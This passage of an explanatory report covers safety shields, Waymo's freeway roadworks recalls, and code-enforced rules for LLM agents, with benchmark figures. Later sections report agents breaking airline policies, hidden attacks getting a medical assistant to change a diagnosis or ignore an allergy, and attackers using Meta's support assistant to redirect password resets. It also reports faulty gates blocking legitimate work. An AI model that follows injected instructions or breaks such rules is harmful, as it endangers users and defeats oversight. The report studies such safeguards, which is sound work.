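| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% |

The shield raised the average score in all four mazes, but in the larger ones, looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep several ghosts from surrounding the player.

This shield also doesn't limit the total risk. It evaluates each move as if the agent will play safely afterwards, but it allows some extra risk again at the next move, and these risks add up. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that once the rule allows some risk, no shield can both enforce the limit in every environment and leave every sufficiently safe agent alone.

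The proof uses a very small example in which, in effect, a coin toss sends an agent into one of two rooms. Each room has a safe exit and a fatal one, and the agent's probability of dying must not exceed 50%. An agent that would take the fatal exit in only one of the rooms is within the limit, but an agent that would take it in both is certain to die. When an agent in the first room heads for the fatal exit, the shield can't determine what that agent would have done in the second. If the shield intervenes, it may be interfering with an acceptable agent, but if it never intervenes in either room, an agent that always takes the fatal exit will die.

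Heck and colleagues give up some of the agent's freedom to keep the total risk within a set limit. Their shields start out strict and permit a further choice only if the risk stays within that limit. In one test, a reckless agent in a slippery corridor fell into a pit 12.5% of the time, which was within the 20% limit. The original kind of shield allowed only 2% of the agent's choices, while a new one that adapts during operation allowed 94%. In a power-management task with a 5% limit, an unshielded agent failed 47.9% of the time. A variant of the shield by Jansen and colleagues blocked nothing and so did not reduce the risk. The new shield reduced it to 4.7% and allowed 84% of the agent's choices, compared with 77% under the original kind.

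### Safe but stuck

A shield can satisfy its safety rule by never letting the agent move, but that makes the agent useless. In Snake, one of the strict shields kept the snake away from apples whenever there was even a slight risk of collision, which gave the opponent time to finish its own apples first. Jansen and colleagues suggest loosening a shield when the agent stops making progress, then tightening it again. Loosening the shield helps when it is too cautious, but not when its rules contradict each other.

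*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a pump in a mine. The pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, because running it then could cause an explosion. The designer assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, every action breaks a rule, so the shield has no action it can allow.

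Their system watches for events that contradict the designer's assumptions. When one occurs, the system pauses the agent and weakens the assumption to fit what has happened. If the agent can no longer satisfy all the rules, the system weakens a rule as well and computes a new shield. In the mine, the new rule is to pump when the water is high and there is no methane.

In tests where methane and high water did coincide, a static shield that had worked perfectly in training failed every time, while the repaired shield succeeded every time. The agent with the repaired shield also earned more reward than a static controller built from the repaired rules. In a version of Seaquest where the oxygen began to run out twice as fast as the model assumed, the static shield always failed and the repaired one always kept the submarine supplied. Two training methods that discourage unsafe behaviour without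 a shield also kept it supplied, but they scored less than half as much as the agent with the repaired shield.

However, success here means obeying the repaired rules, so an agent that left the water high during a methane leak counted as successful. The shield also only keeps a goal within reach and doesn't make the agent pursue it. To require that high water always clears eventually, Georgescu and colleagues had to assume that the methane repeatedly disappears for long enough to pump the water out. Otherwise, the methane might stay for ever, and no controller could meet the requirement safely.

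Repairs also need human review, because a repair can remove the contradiction and still be unsafe. For example, letting the pump run in methane whenever the water is high would remove it just as well, but could cause an explosion in the mine.

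## Driverless cars: a safe-distance formula and limits on where cars may drive

A shield that blocked every action that might lead to a crash would keep a car parked. On a freeway with cars ahead, behind and on both sides, no manoeuvre can guarantee safety, because any of the other drivers might swerve. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) therefore set the more modest aim that a driverless car should never cause an accident and should be careful enough to make up for other people's reasonable mistakes.

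The three researchers, from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, call their approach Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into conditions that software can check. A car must not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It must take care where visibility is poor, and avoid any accident it can avoid without causing another. Like a shield, a check based on these conditions can block actions that violate them, whatever driving system proposes the actions.

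### Deriving the following distance

Suppose one car follows another in a single lane and neither reverses. The worst reasonable case is that the front car brakes as hard as possible while the rear car is speeding up. The calculation needs both cars' speeds and four assumptions:

- *t*, the time the rear car takes to respond
- *a*, the most it might accelerate during that time
- *r*, the braking it can guarantee afterwards
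- *f*, the hardest braking to expect from the front car

If the rear car starts at speed *v*, it travels *vt* + ½*at*² before it begins to brake, by which time its speed is *v* + *at*. Braking to a stop takes another (*v* + *at*)²/2*r*. The front car, starting at speed *u*, travels *u*²/2*f* before it stops. The gap has to cover the difference:

*d* = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)²/2*r* − *u*²/2*f*

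If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero. Comparing where the cars stop is enough, provided the front car brakes harder, because the gap is then smallest either at the beginning or at the end. After the cars reach equal speeds, the front car is always slower, so the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped.

When the gap falls below *d*, the rear car may accelerate at no more than *a* for the next *t* seconds. It must then brake at *r* or harder until the gap is safe again, and if it stops, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe. When the gap shrinks to *d*, it is still just large enough for this response to work, so a car that always responds this way never hits the one in front. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms that no collisions occur in this direction of travel, using a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, and carries the result over to working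 code.

RSS also avoids the rapid growth in the number of states that makes shields hard to compute. The car calculates its highest allowed acceleration with respect to each nearby car separately, then obeys the lowest limit. This works only because the rules never conflict. If they also required a car to speed up when another car approached fast from behind, a car between two others might have to brake and accelerate at the same time.

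### What a cautious assumption costs

Two cars are travelling at 30 m/s (about 67 mph), one behind the other. The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond and, in the worst case, accelerates at 3 m/s² during that time, covering 15.4 metres and reaching 31.5 m/s. The front car, braking at its maximum of 8 m/s², stops in 56.25 metres. If the rear car's guaranteed braking is only 4 m/s², it needs another 124 metres to stop, so the minimum gap is 15.4 + 124 − 56.25, or about 83 metres. If its guaranteed braking is 6 m/s², the 124 metres drops to 82.7 and the gap to about 42 metres.

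The gap between cars determines how many a lane can carry. If each car is 5 metres long, travels at 30 metres per second and keeps exactly the minimum gap, the number passing a point in an hour is (3,600 × 30) / (gap + 5), with the gap in metres.

| Rear car's guaranteed braking | Front car's hardest braking | Minimum gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 42 m | 2,307 |
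| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 83 m | 1,225 |
| 6 m/s² | stops instantly | 98 m | 1,048 |
| 4 m/s² | stops instantly | 139 m | 748 |

Changing one assumption about the rear car's brakes nearly halves the road's capacity. Other drivers are also more likely to cut into a long gap, which forces the car behind to drop back again.

Optimistic assumptions can make the minimum distance too short. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, it stops in 45 metres, and a rear car that has kept the minimum distance may need another 11 metres to avoid a crash. A front car that hits a fallen tree stops even faster. Engineers can test their own car's brakes and allow for rain or ice, but they can only guess how hard another car will brake.

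Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set such numbers, since setting them means deciding what drivers may expect of one another. IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the engineering association IEEE, sets out the kinds of assumption that a safety model for automated driving must make about other road users. It doesn't require Mobileye's formula or fix the values, so the choice between 42 and 83 metres is still open. *Vision Zero* (2019) extends RSS to human-driven cars, as the basis for an automatic system that brakes early.

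### Objects the car fails to perceive

The formula takes the positions and speeds of other cars as given, so its guarantee, like that of any shield, depends on how accurately the car perceives its surroundings. If the sensors miss a stationary lorry, there is no gap to calculate and the car drives on.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that perception is a separate problem and easier to test. Other drivers' reactions to a car have little effect on whether it detects a lorry, so engineers can check the sensors against recorded drives in which they already know what was there. The researchers also propose using at least two independent systems to detect any object. If each system dangerously misses something once in 30,000 hours, and their failures are unrelated, both will fail in the same hour about once in 900 million hours. That is close to the researchers' target of one death per billion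 hours, and they estimate that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to validate the sensing.

This reply is weakest in assuming that the systems fail independently. Heavy fog can make a camera and a laser scanner fail together, and two systems trained on similar recordings may both make errors on the same unusual vehicle. If one failure in a hundred has a common cause, the pair fails about once in 3 million hours, about 300 times the rate obtained by multiplication. Other researchers have tried to account for uncertain perception in the rules themselves. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the field, cites one such version, PURSS.

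### Keeping Waymo's cars off freeways

A car can keep a safe following distance while driving between cones into a closed lane. One way to prevent this is to restrict the car's operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and other conditions in which it may operate. This works much like limiting a software agent's permissions, because a car that stays off freeways can't enter freeway roadworks, whether or not it can recognise them.

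Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, develops its own driving system. It began taking passengers on freeways in 2025, and by November 2026 it offered freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

Waymo's cars had already driven into roadworks that spring. The company's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, lists six occasions in April when cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo found that its system had failed to recognise the roadworks, had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both.

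Waymo restricted freeway driving after each set of incidents. In June it updated the software in all 3,871 affected cars to recognise roadworks better, give them higher priority and slow down near them. It also improved how it handled closures it knew about in advance and gave remote staff more scope to help a car that had entered one. The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

Despite the fix, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Highway 280 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Waymo then suspended freeway driving in its other markets too, but continued to operate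 on city streets.

On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes and involves eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of them. At the end of the month it was still working on a software fix and was keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime. The other recall concerns officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked its view of the officer (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*). Waymo had finished the software update for this recall on 6 November.

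As a gate, the freeway ban has a miss rate of almost zero for this mistake, because the software only has to know which road the car is on. That is much easier than judging whether scattered cones mean a lane is closed. But the ban blocks every freeway trip that would have gone well. It clearly protects road workers. Its effect on everyone else is harder to judge, because the same journeys take longer and use streets with junctions, cyclists and pedestrians.

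A narrower restriction would block only the stretches with roadworks. Waymo's June changes included something similar for closures planned in advance, which would suit the Phoenix cases. But this approach depends on a complete and current list of closures, which won't include a police patrol that slows traffic without notice.

In the spring, Waymo imposed the limits itself and lifted them when it judged the problem solved. In November, California took over that decision, and its ban lasts until Waymo shows the department that its corrections work. An outside regulator is slower to restore useful service but less likely to lift a restriction too early for commercial reasons.

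### A good average and a rare mistake

Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The figure covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to the end of June 2026. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, or about 182 crashes instead of 1,023. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the reduction was 95%. An independent study found 68% fewer crashes over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

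This is strong evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers on the city streets where they operate. It has little bearing on freeway roadworks, because Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes freeways and counts only crashes. A car that drives past a road crew without hitting anyone doesn't affect the result. Restrictions on where the cars may go also partly explain the good record. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

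Even a mistake that did injure people could barely change the average. Suppose a fault in recognising roadworks caused one injury crash every 10 million miles. Over Waymo's total distance, that would add 27 crashes and lower the reduction from 82% to 80%. Passengers might reasonably accept that, but a road worker might not, because road workers would bear much more of the added risk than the average person.

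Deaths are rarer than injuries, so measuring their rate takes far more driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the human rate at about one fatal accident per million hours. A car with that rate has about a 37% chance of driving a million hours, or 30 million miles, without one. Demonstrating a rate a thousand times lower would take around 30 billion miles, more than a hundred times Waymo's total. They add that the count must start again whenever a line of the planning code changes. An update can indeed introduce a rare fault that earlier driving could not have revealed, but restarting the count every time is too strict, because a long record over many versions is some evidence of how carefully a company tests its changes.

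Cars in a fleet also tend to make the same mistakes. When one person misreads a row of cones, the next driver will probably read it correctly, but Waymo's cars run similar software, and seven of them made the same kind of mistake on one day in May. A fix that works can likewise help the whole fleet, and the June update reached every affected car within two weeks.

The case for the ban is that Waymo knew about the mistake and had issued a fix, yet it happened again with workers in the road. The eleven incidents don't prove that Waymo's cars handle roadworks worse than people do. Human drivers enter closed lanes too, and the police reports behind the human figures leave out incidents that didn't end in a crash.

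Stopped school buses pose a similar problem, but one that is harder to solve by restricting where cars drive. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes set off again while its red lights were still flashing. In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the recall's software update had worked, since most of the violations it knew of had happened afterwards. Waymo can run a taxi service without using freeways, but to avoid school buses it would have to keep its cars off most residential streets every school morning and afternoon.

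## Customer-service, in-car and medical assistants: rules enforced in code

An airline's booking system records which flights have departed, so software can check a rule about them far more easily than a car can recognise roadworks. Yet in τ²-Bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, an agent can cancel a flight that the passenger has already taken. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, say this happens because the airline's policy against it appears only in the model's prompt, and the tool that cancels tickets doesn't check it. According to *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), the policy even includes two warnings that the booking software does not check the cancellation rules.

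Such mistakes are easy to overlook because nothing visibly fails. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (*Reason Less, Verify More*, 2026) ran a small model, GPT-4o-mini, on the airline tasks. In 78% of its failures, the database ended up wrong but no tool reported an error.

### Moving a rule into the tool

Hong and colleagues, who work at Carnegie Mellon University, put the rules into the software around the tools. The ordinary cancellation tool in their airline example needs only a ticket number. Their version also asks for a customer ID, so that it can check who owns the ticket. With the rule about past flights added in the same form, the tool would work like this:

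```
cancel_ticket(user_id, ticket_id):
    ticket = bookings[ticket_id]
    if user_id != ticket.user:
        refuse("This ticket belongs to another customer.")
    if ticket.has_departed_flight:
        refuse("A flight on this ticket has already departed.")
    cancel(ticket)
```

Each check is a precondition that must be true before the action can go ahead. The check on past flights uses only the airline's records, so what the customer tells the model can't affect it. The ownership check is weaker because the model fills in the customer ID. Unless other code has verified that ID, a model could pass the check by copying the ID from the booking. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with a gate that takes such facts from the company's database and a log of earlier events, never from the model's statements.

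Moving a rule into code helps only if the code is correct. In spring 2026, hackers took over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant to send password resets to their own email addresses. In its breach notice, quoted in Whittaker's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (2026), Meta blamed a bug in separate code that should have compared the address given with the one on the account. Meta notified at least 20,225 people, and Europa Press' *La brecha de seguridad en la IA de soporte de Meta* (2026) later put the number of affected accounts at 34,000.

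Hong and colleagues consider six types of hard rule. The cancellation code above is an example of API validation.

| Type | How it works | Airline example |
|---|---|---|
| API validation | Checks the details of a tool call before running it | Cancel a ticket only if it belongs to this customer |
| Schema constraint | Rejects output that has the wrong form | Accept only a valid call to an airline tool or a message to the customer |
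| Temporal logic | Requires events to happen in a certain order | Block all other tools until the customer has logged in |
| Information flow | Controls where data can go | Keep other passengers' details from reaching the agent |
| User confirmation | Has the software, not the model, ask the user | Ask the customer to confirm before cancelling |
| Response template | Replaces the model's wording with fixed text | Show a standard summary after a cancellation |

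### Most safety tests don't state their rules

Hong and colleagues reviewed benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks used to compare AI systems, to find out how often researchers state rules precisely enough to enforce. They searched papers from January 2022 to March 2026 and narrowed 553 candidates to 80 benchmarks that test the safety or security of agents.

Of these, 49 (61%) gave the agent no safety instructions. In the AgentHarm benchmark, for example, agents are supposed to refuse to forge a passport, but no instruction states that safety takes priority over the user's request. Another 19 (24%) stated only general goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe", without defining the term. So 85% stated no verifiable requirement. Seven stated verifiable requirements, and the other five gave too little information to classify.

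Common sense doesn't fill the gap, because researchers disagree about what it requires. One benchmark requires an agent always to ask before sharing private information, while another requires it to judge whether sharing suits the situation. Even within CRMArena-Pro, a benchmark that covers customer records, one task requires an agent to refuse to say whether a sales lead is qualified, and another requires it to answer an almost identical question.

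The 85% figure applies to research benchmarks, and companies may write more precise rules for their own agents. But developers tune agents to do well on benchmarks, so vague requirements in them can affect products too.

### How many rules code can enforce

Next, Hong and colleagues went through the policies of three benchmarks rule by rule. τ²-Bench supplied the airline policy, and CAR-bench supplied one for a voice assistant that handles navigation and car functions such as fog lights. MedAgentBench, which tests an assistant for electronic medical records, had no safety policy, so the researchers used AI models to write one. GPT-5.2 drafted 50 rules, and an automated hazard analysis, which starts from possible harms and derives rules to prevent them, added 38.

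The researchers set aside sentences that weren't rules for the agent, such as a statement that a customer's profile contains an email address. For each remaining sentence, they judged whether any of the six types of hard rule could enforce it.

| Benchmark | Rules considered | Enforceable in code | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 51 | 42 | 82% |
| CAR-bench | 18 | 17 | 94% |
| MedAgentBench | 57 | 34 | 60% |
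| All three | 126 | 93 | 74% |

Of the 93 enforceable rules, 88 (95%) needed only simple methods: API validation, schema constraints, user confirmation or response templates. API validation alone was enough for 81% of the enforceable rules in τ²-Bench, 65% in CAR-bench and 47% in MedAgentBench. The other five rules, all medical, needed temporal logic or information-flow control.

The overall figure of 74% depends heavily on the AI-written medical policy. For the two policies that people wrote, the share is 86%. Turning an enforceable rule into code may also take expert knowledge. The researchers implemented only 23 of the 34 enforceable medical rules. The benchmark already enforced one, and the other ten required medical knowledge the researchers lacked, such as which dosage units suit which drugs. A hospital would have that knowledge but would still need someone to turn it into code.

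### What enforcement did to violations and completed tasks

Hong and colleagues ran agents with and without enforcement. The prompt always included the full policy, and an AI model played the user. The tests consisted of 50 airline tasks, 100 in-car tasks and 300 medical-records tasks, plus 50 medical tasks in which the user tried to manipulate the agent into breaking a rule.

To count violations without enforcement, the researchers had the checks record forbidden calls instead of blocking them. Some checks needed a detail that the ordinary tool didn't ask for, such as the customer ID. For these, they paused the run, asked the model to repeat the call with that detail, and then resumed with the original call. If the model couldn't supply the detail, they counted a violation, so the totals may include some harmless calls. If the model wouldn't repeat the same call after several tries, they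 recorded the result as unknown.

| Test and model | Runs with a violation, no enforcement | Tasks completed, no enforcement | Tasks completed, with enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| τ²-Bench, GPT-5 | 20% (10% unknown) | 68% | 70% |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| MedAgentBench, GPT-5 | 23% (0.3% unknown) | 59% | 67% |
| MedAgentBench with manipulative users, GPT-5 | 62% (4% unknown) | not measured | not measured |

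With enforcement, the violation rate was zero in every test, which was guaranteed because the same checks blocked forbidden calls and defined what counted as a violation. CAR-bench's own measure of policy compliance, which is more independent and relies partly on an AI judge, rose from 0.83 to 0.97.

Agents completed more tasks with enforcement in every comparison, but only the gains on CAR-bench and MedAgentBench were too large to attribute to chance. On τ²-Bench, GPT-5 completed 35 of 50 tasks instead of 34. The medical gain also depends on the baseline. The table compares two versions of a set of eight specific tools, but MedAgentBench originally gave the agent two general-purpose tools. With those, GPT-5 completed 64% of tasks and broke rules in 39% of runs. The gain in completed tasks over that baseline is only 3 percentage points and could be chance. The experiment is therefore good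 evidence that these rules did not make the agents much less useful, but weaker evidence that they made them more useful.

### Why blocking an action can help finish the task

Hong and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the agents' logs. Without a check, a forbidden action goes through and the agent finishes with the wrong result. When a check blocks the action, the agent gets an error message identifying the rule it broke, and it often finds a permitted way to do the job.

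*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* describes a task in which an airline customer with a basic-economy ticket wants to change flights. The airline doesn't allow changes on those tickets, but the customer could upgrade first and then change flights. The agent tried to change the flights first, and the software gate blocked the change. An agent that understood the reason could complete the request by upgrading the ticket first.

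Sankar and colleagues tested how much it helps to tell an agent why its action was refused. They ran five Qwen models on τ²-Bench's airline, retail and telecom tasks. The agents completed 72.7% of tasks without a gate, 68.9% when the gate simply refused, and 70.9% when it also named the broken rule and gave a hint. Agents that received a reason repeated blocked calls less often. They also met the missing requirement and carried out the action in 48 of 526 cases, compared with 34 of 620 without a reason. Successful retries were still rare, partly because the policy ruled out some actions altogether. The models were small, and larger ones may make better use of an explanation.

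A block can also produce the right result without any retry. In *PolicyGuard*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) count 24 of the 50 airline tasks where the agent should refuse the customer's request. The benchmark checks the final state of the database, so blocking a forbidden cancellation can be enough to pass such a task, even if the agent learns nothing from the block. In one task that Reddy and colleagues tested, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation. Agents with gates succeeded in all 16 attempts, while those without succeeded in at most one.

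Reddy and colleagues also found that the gains came mainly from tasks where a gate blocked an action. GPT-5.2 completed 61.2% of airline tasks without gates and 71.6% with them. Its success rate rose from 33.3% to 66.7% on the 18 tasks where a gate blocked something and fell from 76.9% to 74.4% on the other 32. The gates brought no gain in retail, where the tools already refuse many forbidden actions. Part of the benefit in the airline tests therefore comes from adding checks that a well-built booking system would already have had.

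### Checks that block legitimate work

Enforcement can also make an agent much less useful if the checks are poor. Kang and colleagues tested ToolGuard, a system that turns a written policy into code, on the airline tasks. They counted a task as completed only if the agent succeeded in all four attempts.

| Model | All tasks, no guard | All tasks, ToolGuard | Tasks that require a change, no guard | Tasks that require a change, ToolGuard |
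|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 19% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 50% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 23% | 12% |

ToolGuard improved refusals for all three models but blocked too many legitimate changes. Sonnet lost the most because it had been completing half of the tasks that required a change. Kang and colleagues had an interest in the outcome because they were comparing ToolGuard with their own system, but others have found similar faults in hand-written checks. One of the four checks by Reddy and colleagues, which covered baggage allowances, blocked 42 calls, 40 of which were part of the correct solution. Their cancellation check was right all 161 times.

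Some faulty rules make the agent useless. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a language model turn τ²-Bench's airline and retail policies into code. The model translated "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer had logged in, including the two tools that perform the login, so no conversation could get past that step. Another rule required the customer's approval for eight tools that only look up information, so even checking a flight's status would have needed confirmation.

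Yu and colleagues therefore check the rules before using them. They first use ordinary code to find rules that block their own preconditions or refer to details a tool doesn't have. This step repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed airline rules and 13% of the retail ones. They then replay old conversations to find rules that would have blocked good work. During development, one rule refused 95.9% of the calls it covered in successful conversations. With the final rules, violations fell from 66.3% to 2.6% of the airline agent's data-changing calls, and the agent completed at least as many tasks as before.

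### Narrow jobs with known rules

All three assistants in the experiment by Hong and colleagues have a narrow job, a fixed set of tools and a policy written in advance, so programmers can go through the tools one by one and decide what each must never do. This is much harder for an agent that can run any command or visit any website. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents in the review had verifiable rules that applied across all its tasks. Only five of the 25 benchmarks for agents with a specific job had such rules.

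The conditions were also favourable because the researchers wrote the checks for the same policies they tested the agents on. A real airline changes its fares and rules, and its customers make unexpected requests. Reddy and colleagues, whose tests have the same weakness, suggest freezing the checks and trying them on new tasks.

Strict permissions can also prevent useful work. In a second set of tests, covering seven areas such as travel, finance and medicine, Sankar and colleagues gave the agents permission to read records but not to change them. The gate enforced these permissions as configured, and completion of ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecom, where tasks rarely required changing a record, completion stayed at about 75%.

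### The rules that code could not enforce

Hong and colleagues found four kinds of rule among the 33 that code couldn't enforce:

- Rules about tone, such as a requirement that a medical assistant remain neutral.
- Rules against making things up. The airline agent, for example, must not give information that came from neither the customer nor its tools.
- Rules about how to conduct a conversation, such as asking for the customer's details before the trip details.
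- Rules that need common sense, such as not offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it.

All four depend on what people mean or how the agent talks to them. A program can look up whether a flight has departed, but the database doesn't record whether a customer has asked for compensation. The customer might write "I want my money back" or only complain about a ruined holiday.

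Developers can sometimes replace such a rule with one that code can check. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking compensation until the customer's reply exactly matches the word "compensation". That is easy to enforce, but it would turn away a customer who asks for their money back instead. To enforce the order of questions, developers could split the work between agents, so that the agent handling the trip starts only after another has collected the customer's details. This preserves the rule's purpose but requires a redesign.

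Another option is a judge that reads the conversation. Kang and colleagues had a second model review every proposed booking change against the policy and the dialogue. On the same test of four successes in a row, GPT-5.4 rose from 46% to 58%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 72% to 78% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 48% to 60%. When they hid the dialogue from a simpler version of the judge, the agent failed all 104 runs that required a change, because the judge couldn't check whether the customer had agreed to it. When Yu and colleagues built their own version of this system, the average run took 74% longer.

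Kang and colleagues estimate that about two-thirds of the airline requirements depend on such steps in the conversation, which seems to contradict the 82% that Hong and colleagues consider enforceable. The figures probably differ mainly because the two groups count different things. Hong and colleagues count a rule as enforceable if developers could add something to the product to enforce it, such as a confirmation screen, whereas Kang and colleagues consider what a guard can decide from the tool call alone.

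Checks on tool calls cannot stop an agent from causing harm through its reply. In the tests by Sankar and colleagues, attacks of this kind still succeeded in 30.2% of customer-service and travel runs with the gate, compared with 41.0% without it. Some attacks got the medical assistant to change a diagnosis or ignore an allergy in its answer alone. A company can be liable for such answers. Hong and colleagues cite Air Canada, which had to pay a customer its chatbot misled.

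### Better models as a substitute for rules

On τ²-Bench, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of runs with a violation from 52% to 20%. GPT-5's true figure could be as high as 30%, because it is unknown whether another 10% of its runs had a violation. GPT-5 also completed 34 of the 50 tasks, compared with 18 for GPT-4o and 24 for GPT-4o with enforcement. An airline that cared only about completed tasks would gain more from upgrading the model than from adding rules.

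But GPT-5 still broke at least one rule in 10 of the 50 runs, although its prompt included every rule and code could have enforced them all. When code did enforce them, even GPT-4o broke none, because a correct check works whichever model the company uses. Better models and enforcement work together, since GPT-5 with enforcement had the best results on both measures.

Later models have the same problem. The gates that Reddy and colleagues used blocked at least one call in 43 of GPT-5.2's 250 runs, though some of those blocks may have been mistaken. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tested agents on customer-records tasks that included explicit prohibitions. Across sixteen sets of runs, agents broke a prohibition in 8.8% of 2,640 attempts. They failed about a third of all attempts, and in most of those failures they broke no prohibition but left required work undone. Blocking forbidden actions can't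 fix those failures, which is a good reason to want better models as well.

Greater ability can create new risks. Among the Qwen3.5 models that Sankar and colleagues tested, the smallest completed 20.2% of ordinary tasks in the second set of tests, and 3.1% of the attacks hidden in material it read succeeded. For the largest model, the figures were 67.4% and 37.0%. The smallest model was probably safer only because it was bad at carrying out any instructions, including an attacker's. With the gate on, only 4.9% of these attacks succeeded against the largest model, but it completed just 12.8% of ordinary tasks because the agents had no permission to change anything.

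## An assistant with access to email and payments: which rules can be guaranteed

To enforce the rule against cancelling past flights, software needs only the booking record. Other rules depend on what an agent has already done, what it will do later or what a piece of text means, and code can't always enforce them. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out mathematically where the limits lie. The running example is an assistant that can send email and transfer money for its user, under three rules:

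- It must never email personal data to anyone who is not on an approved list.
- It must never transfer more than a set amount to any one recipient in a day.
- After the user revokes its access, it must send nothing further.

Code can enforce the transfer limit and the rule about revoked access exactly. The rule about personal data needs a judge, because no database records whether a newly written paragraph contains personal data. The gate has to check all three rules before the assistant acts, because a sent email can't be recalled.

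### A daily cap in numbers

Suppose the cap is $500. The gate keeps a running total for each recipient each day, starting at zero. It allows a transfer if the total would stay at or below $500, and then updates the total. Otherwise it blocks the transfer and leaves the total unchanged.

| Proposed transfer | Total so far today | Total if allowed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 to Anna | $0 | $200 | Allow |
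| $250 to Anna | $200 | $450 | Allow |
| $100 to Anna | $450 | $550 | Block |
| $100 to Ben | $0 | $100 | Allow |
| $50 to Anna | $450 | $500 | Allow |

A gate without a running total would have allowed all five transfers, because none exceeds $500. The rule about revoked access needs even less memory, since the gate only has to store one yes-or-no value for whether access has been revoked.

The date has to come from a trusted clock, because if the model supplied it, a wrong date would reset the allowance. The cap also applies to each recipient separately, so an agent can send $10,000 by paying twenty people $500 each without breaking the rule. A person with two accounts may count as two recipients.

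### Rules that break at a definite moment

Ray's first theorem gives two conditions that a rule must meet for a gate to enforce it perfectly. Perfect enforcement means that the gate never lets the agent break the rule, whatever the agent proposes, and never blocks or changes anything the agent does while its behaviour complies. The first condition is that every violation happens at a definite step, after which nothing can put it right. The second is that the gate can keep a record that identifies this step before it happens. Any rule that meets both conditions can be enforced perfectly.

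The cap meets them. The violation is the transfer that takes the total past $500, and the running total is the record.

A gate that allows or blocks each of the agent's actions cannot guarantee the rule "every payment is eventually confirmed". If the gate blocks a payment, it may be stopping an agent that would have confirmed it a minute later. If the gate allows the payment, the money is gone and the confirmation may never come. The gate can never establish later that the agent has broken the rule, because the confirmation might still come.

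The general proof extends this reasoning. If a rule has no definite moment of violation, some endless sequence of actions breaks it even though the agent could have put things right after any step. The gate has to allow each step, because a compliant agent could have started the same way, so it allows the whole sequence. Shields have the same limit, so they can't guarantee that a car eventually arrives.

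A designer can still achieve most of what the confirmation rule was for. If payments can wait, software can hold each one until its confirmation arrives. Ray points out that an older type of monitor, the edit automaton, relies on this ability to delay actions. The designer could instead use a stricter rule with a definite violation, such as "no payment without an earlier confirmation". "No new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed" is also enforceable and leaves at most one payment unconfirmed.

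Ray also considers gates that replace an action with a safer one, such as the same email without its attachment. This can preserve more of the assistant's usefulness than blocking the action entirely, but it doesn't let gates enforce any additional rules.

### Finding rules that can never apply

A company with hundreds of rules might want a program that flags any rule that could never block anything, since such a rule probably contains a mistake. Ray proves that no program can do this for every rule if rules can raise and lower two counters and test whether either is zero. Two such counters can imitate any computer program, so checking every rule would require determining whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which no general method can do. A gate can still enforce these rules one action at a time.

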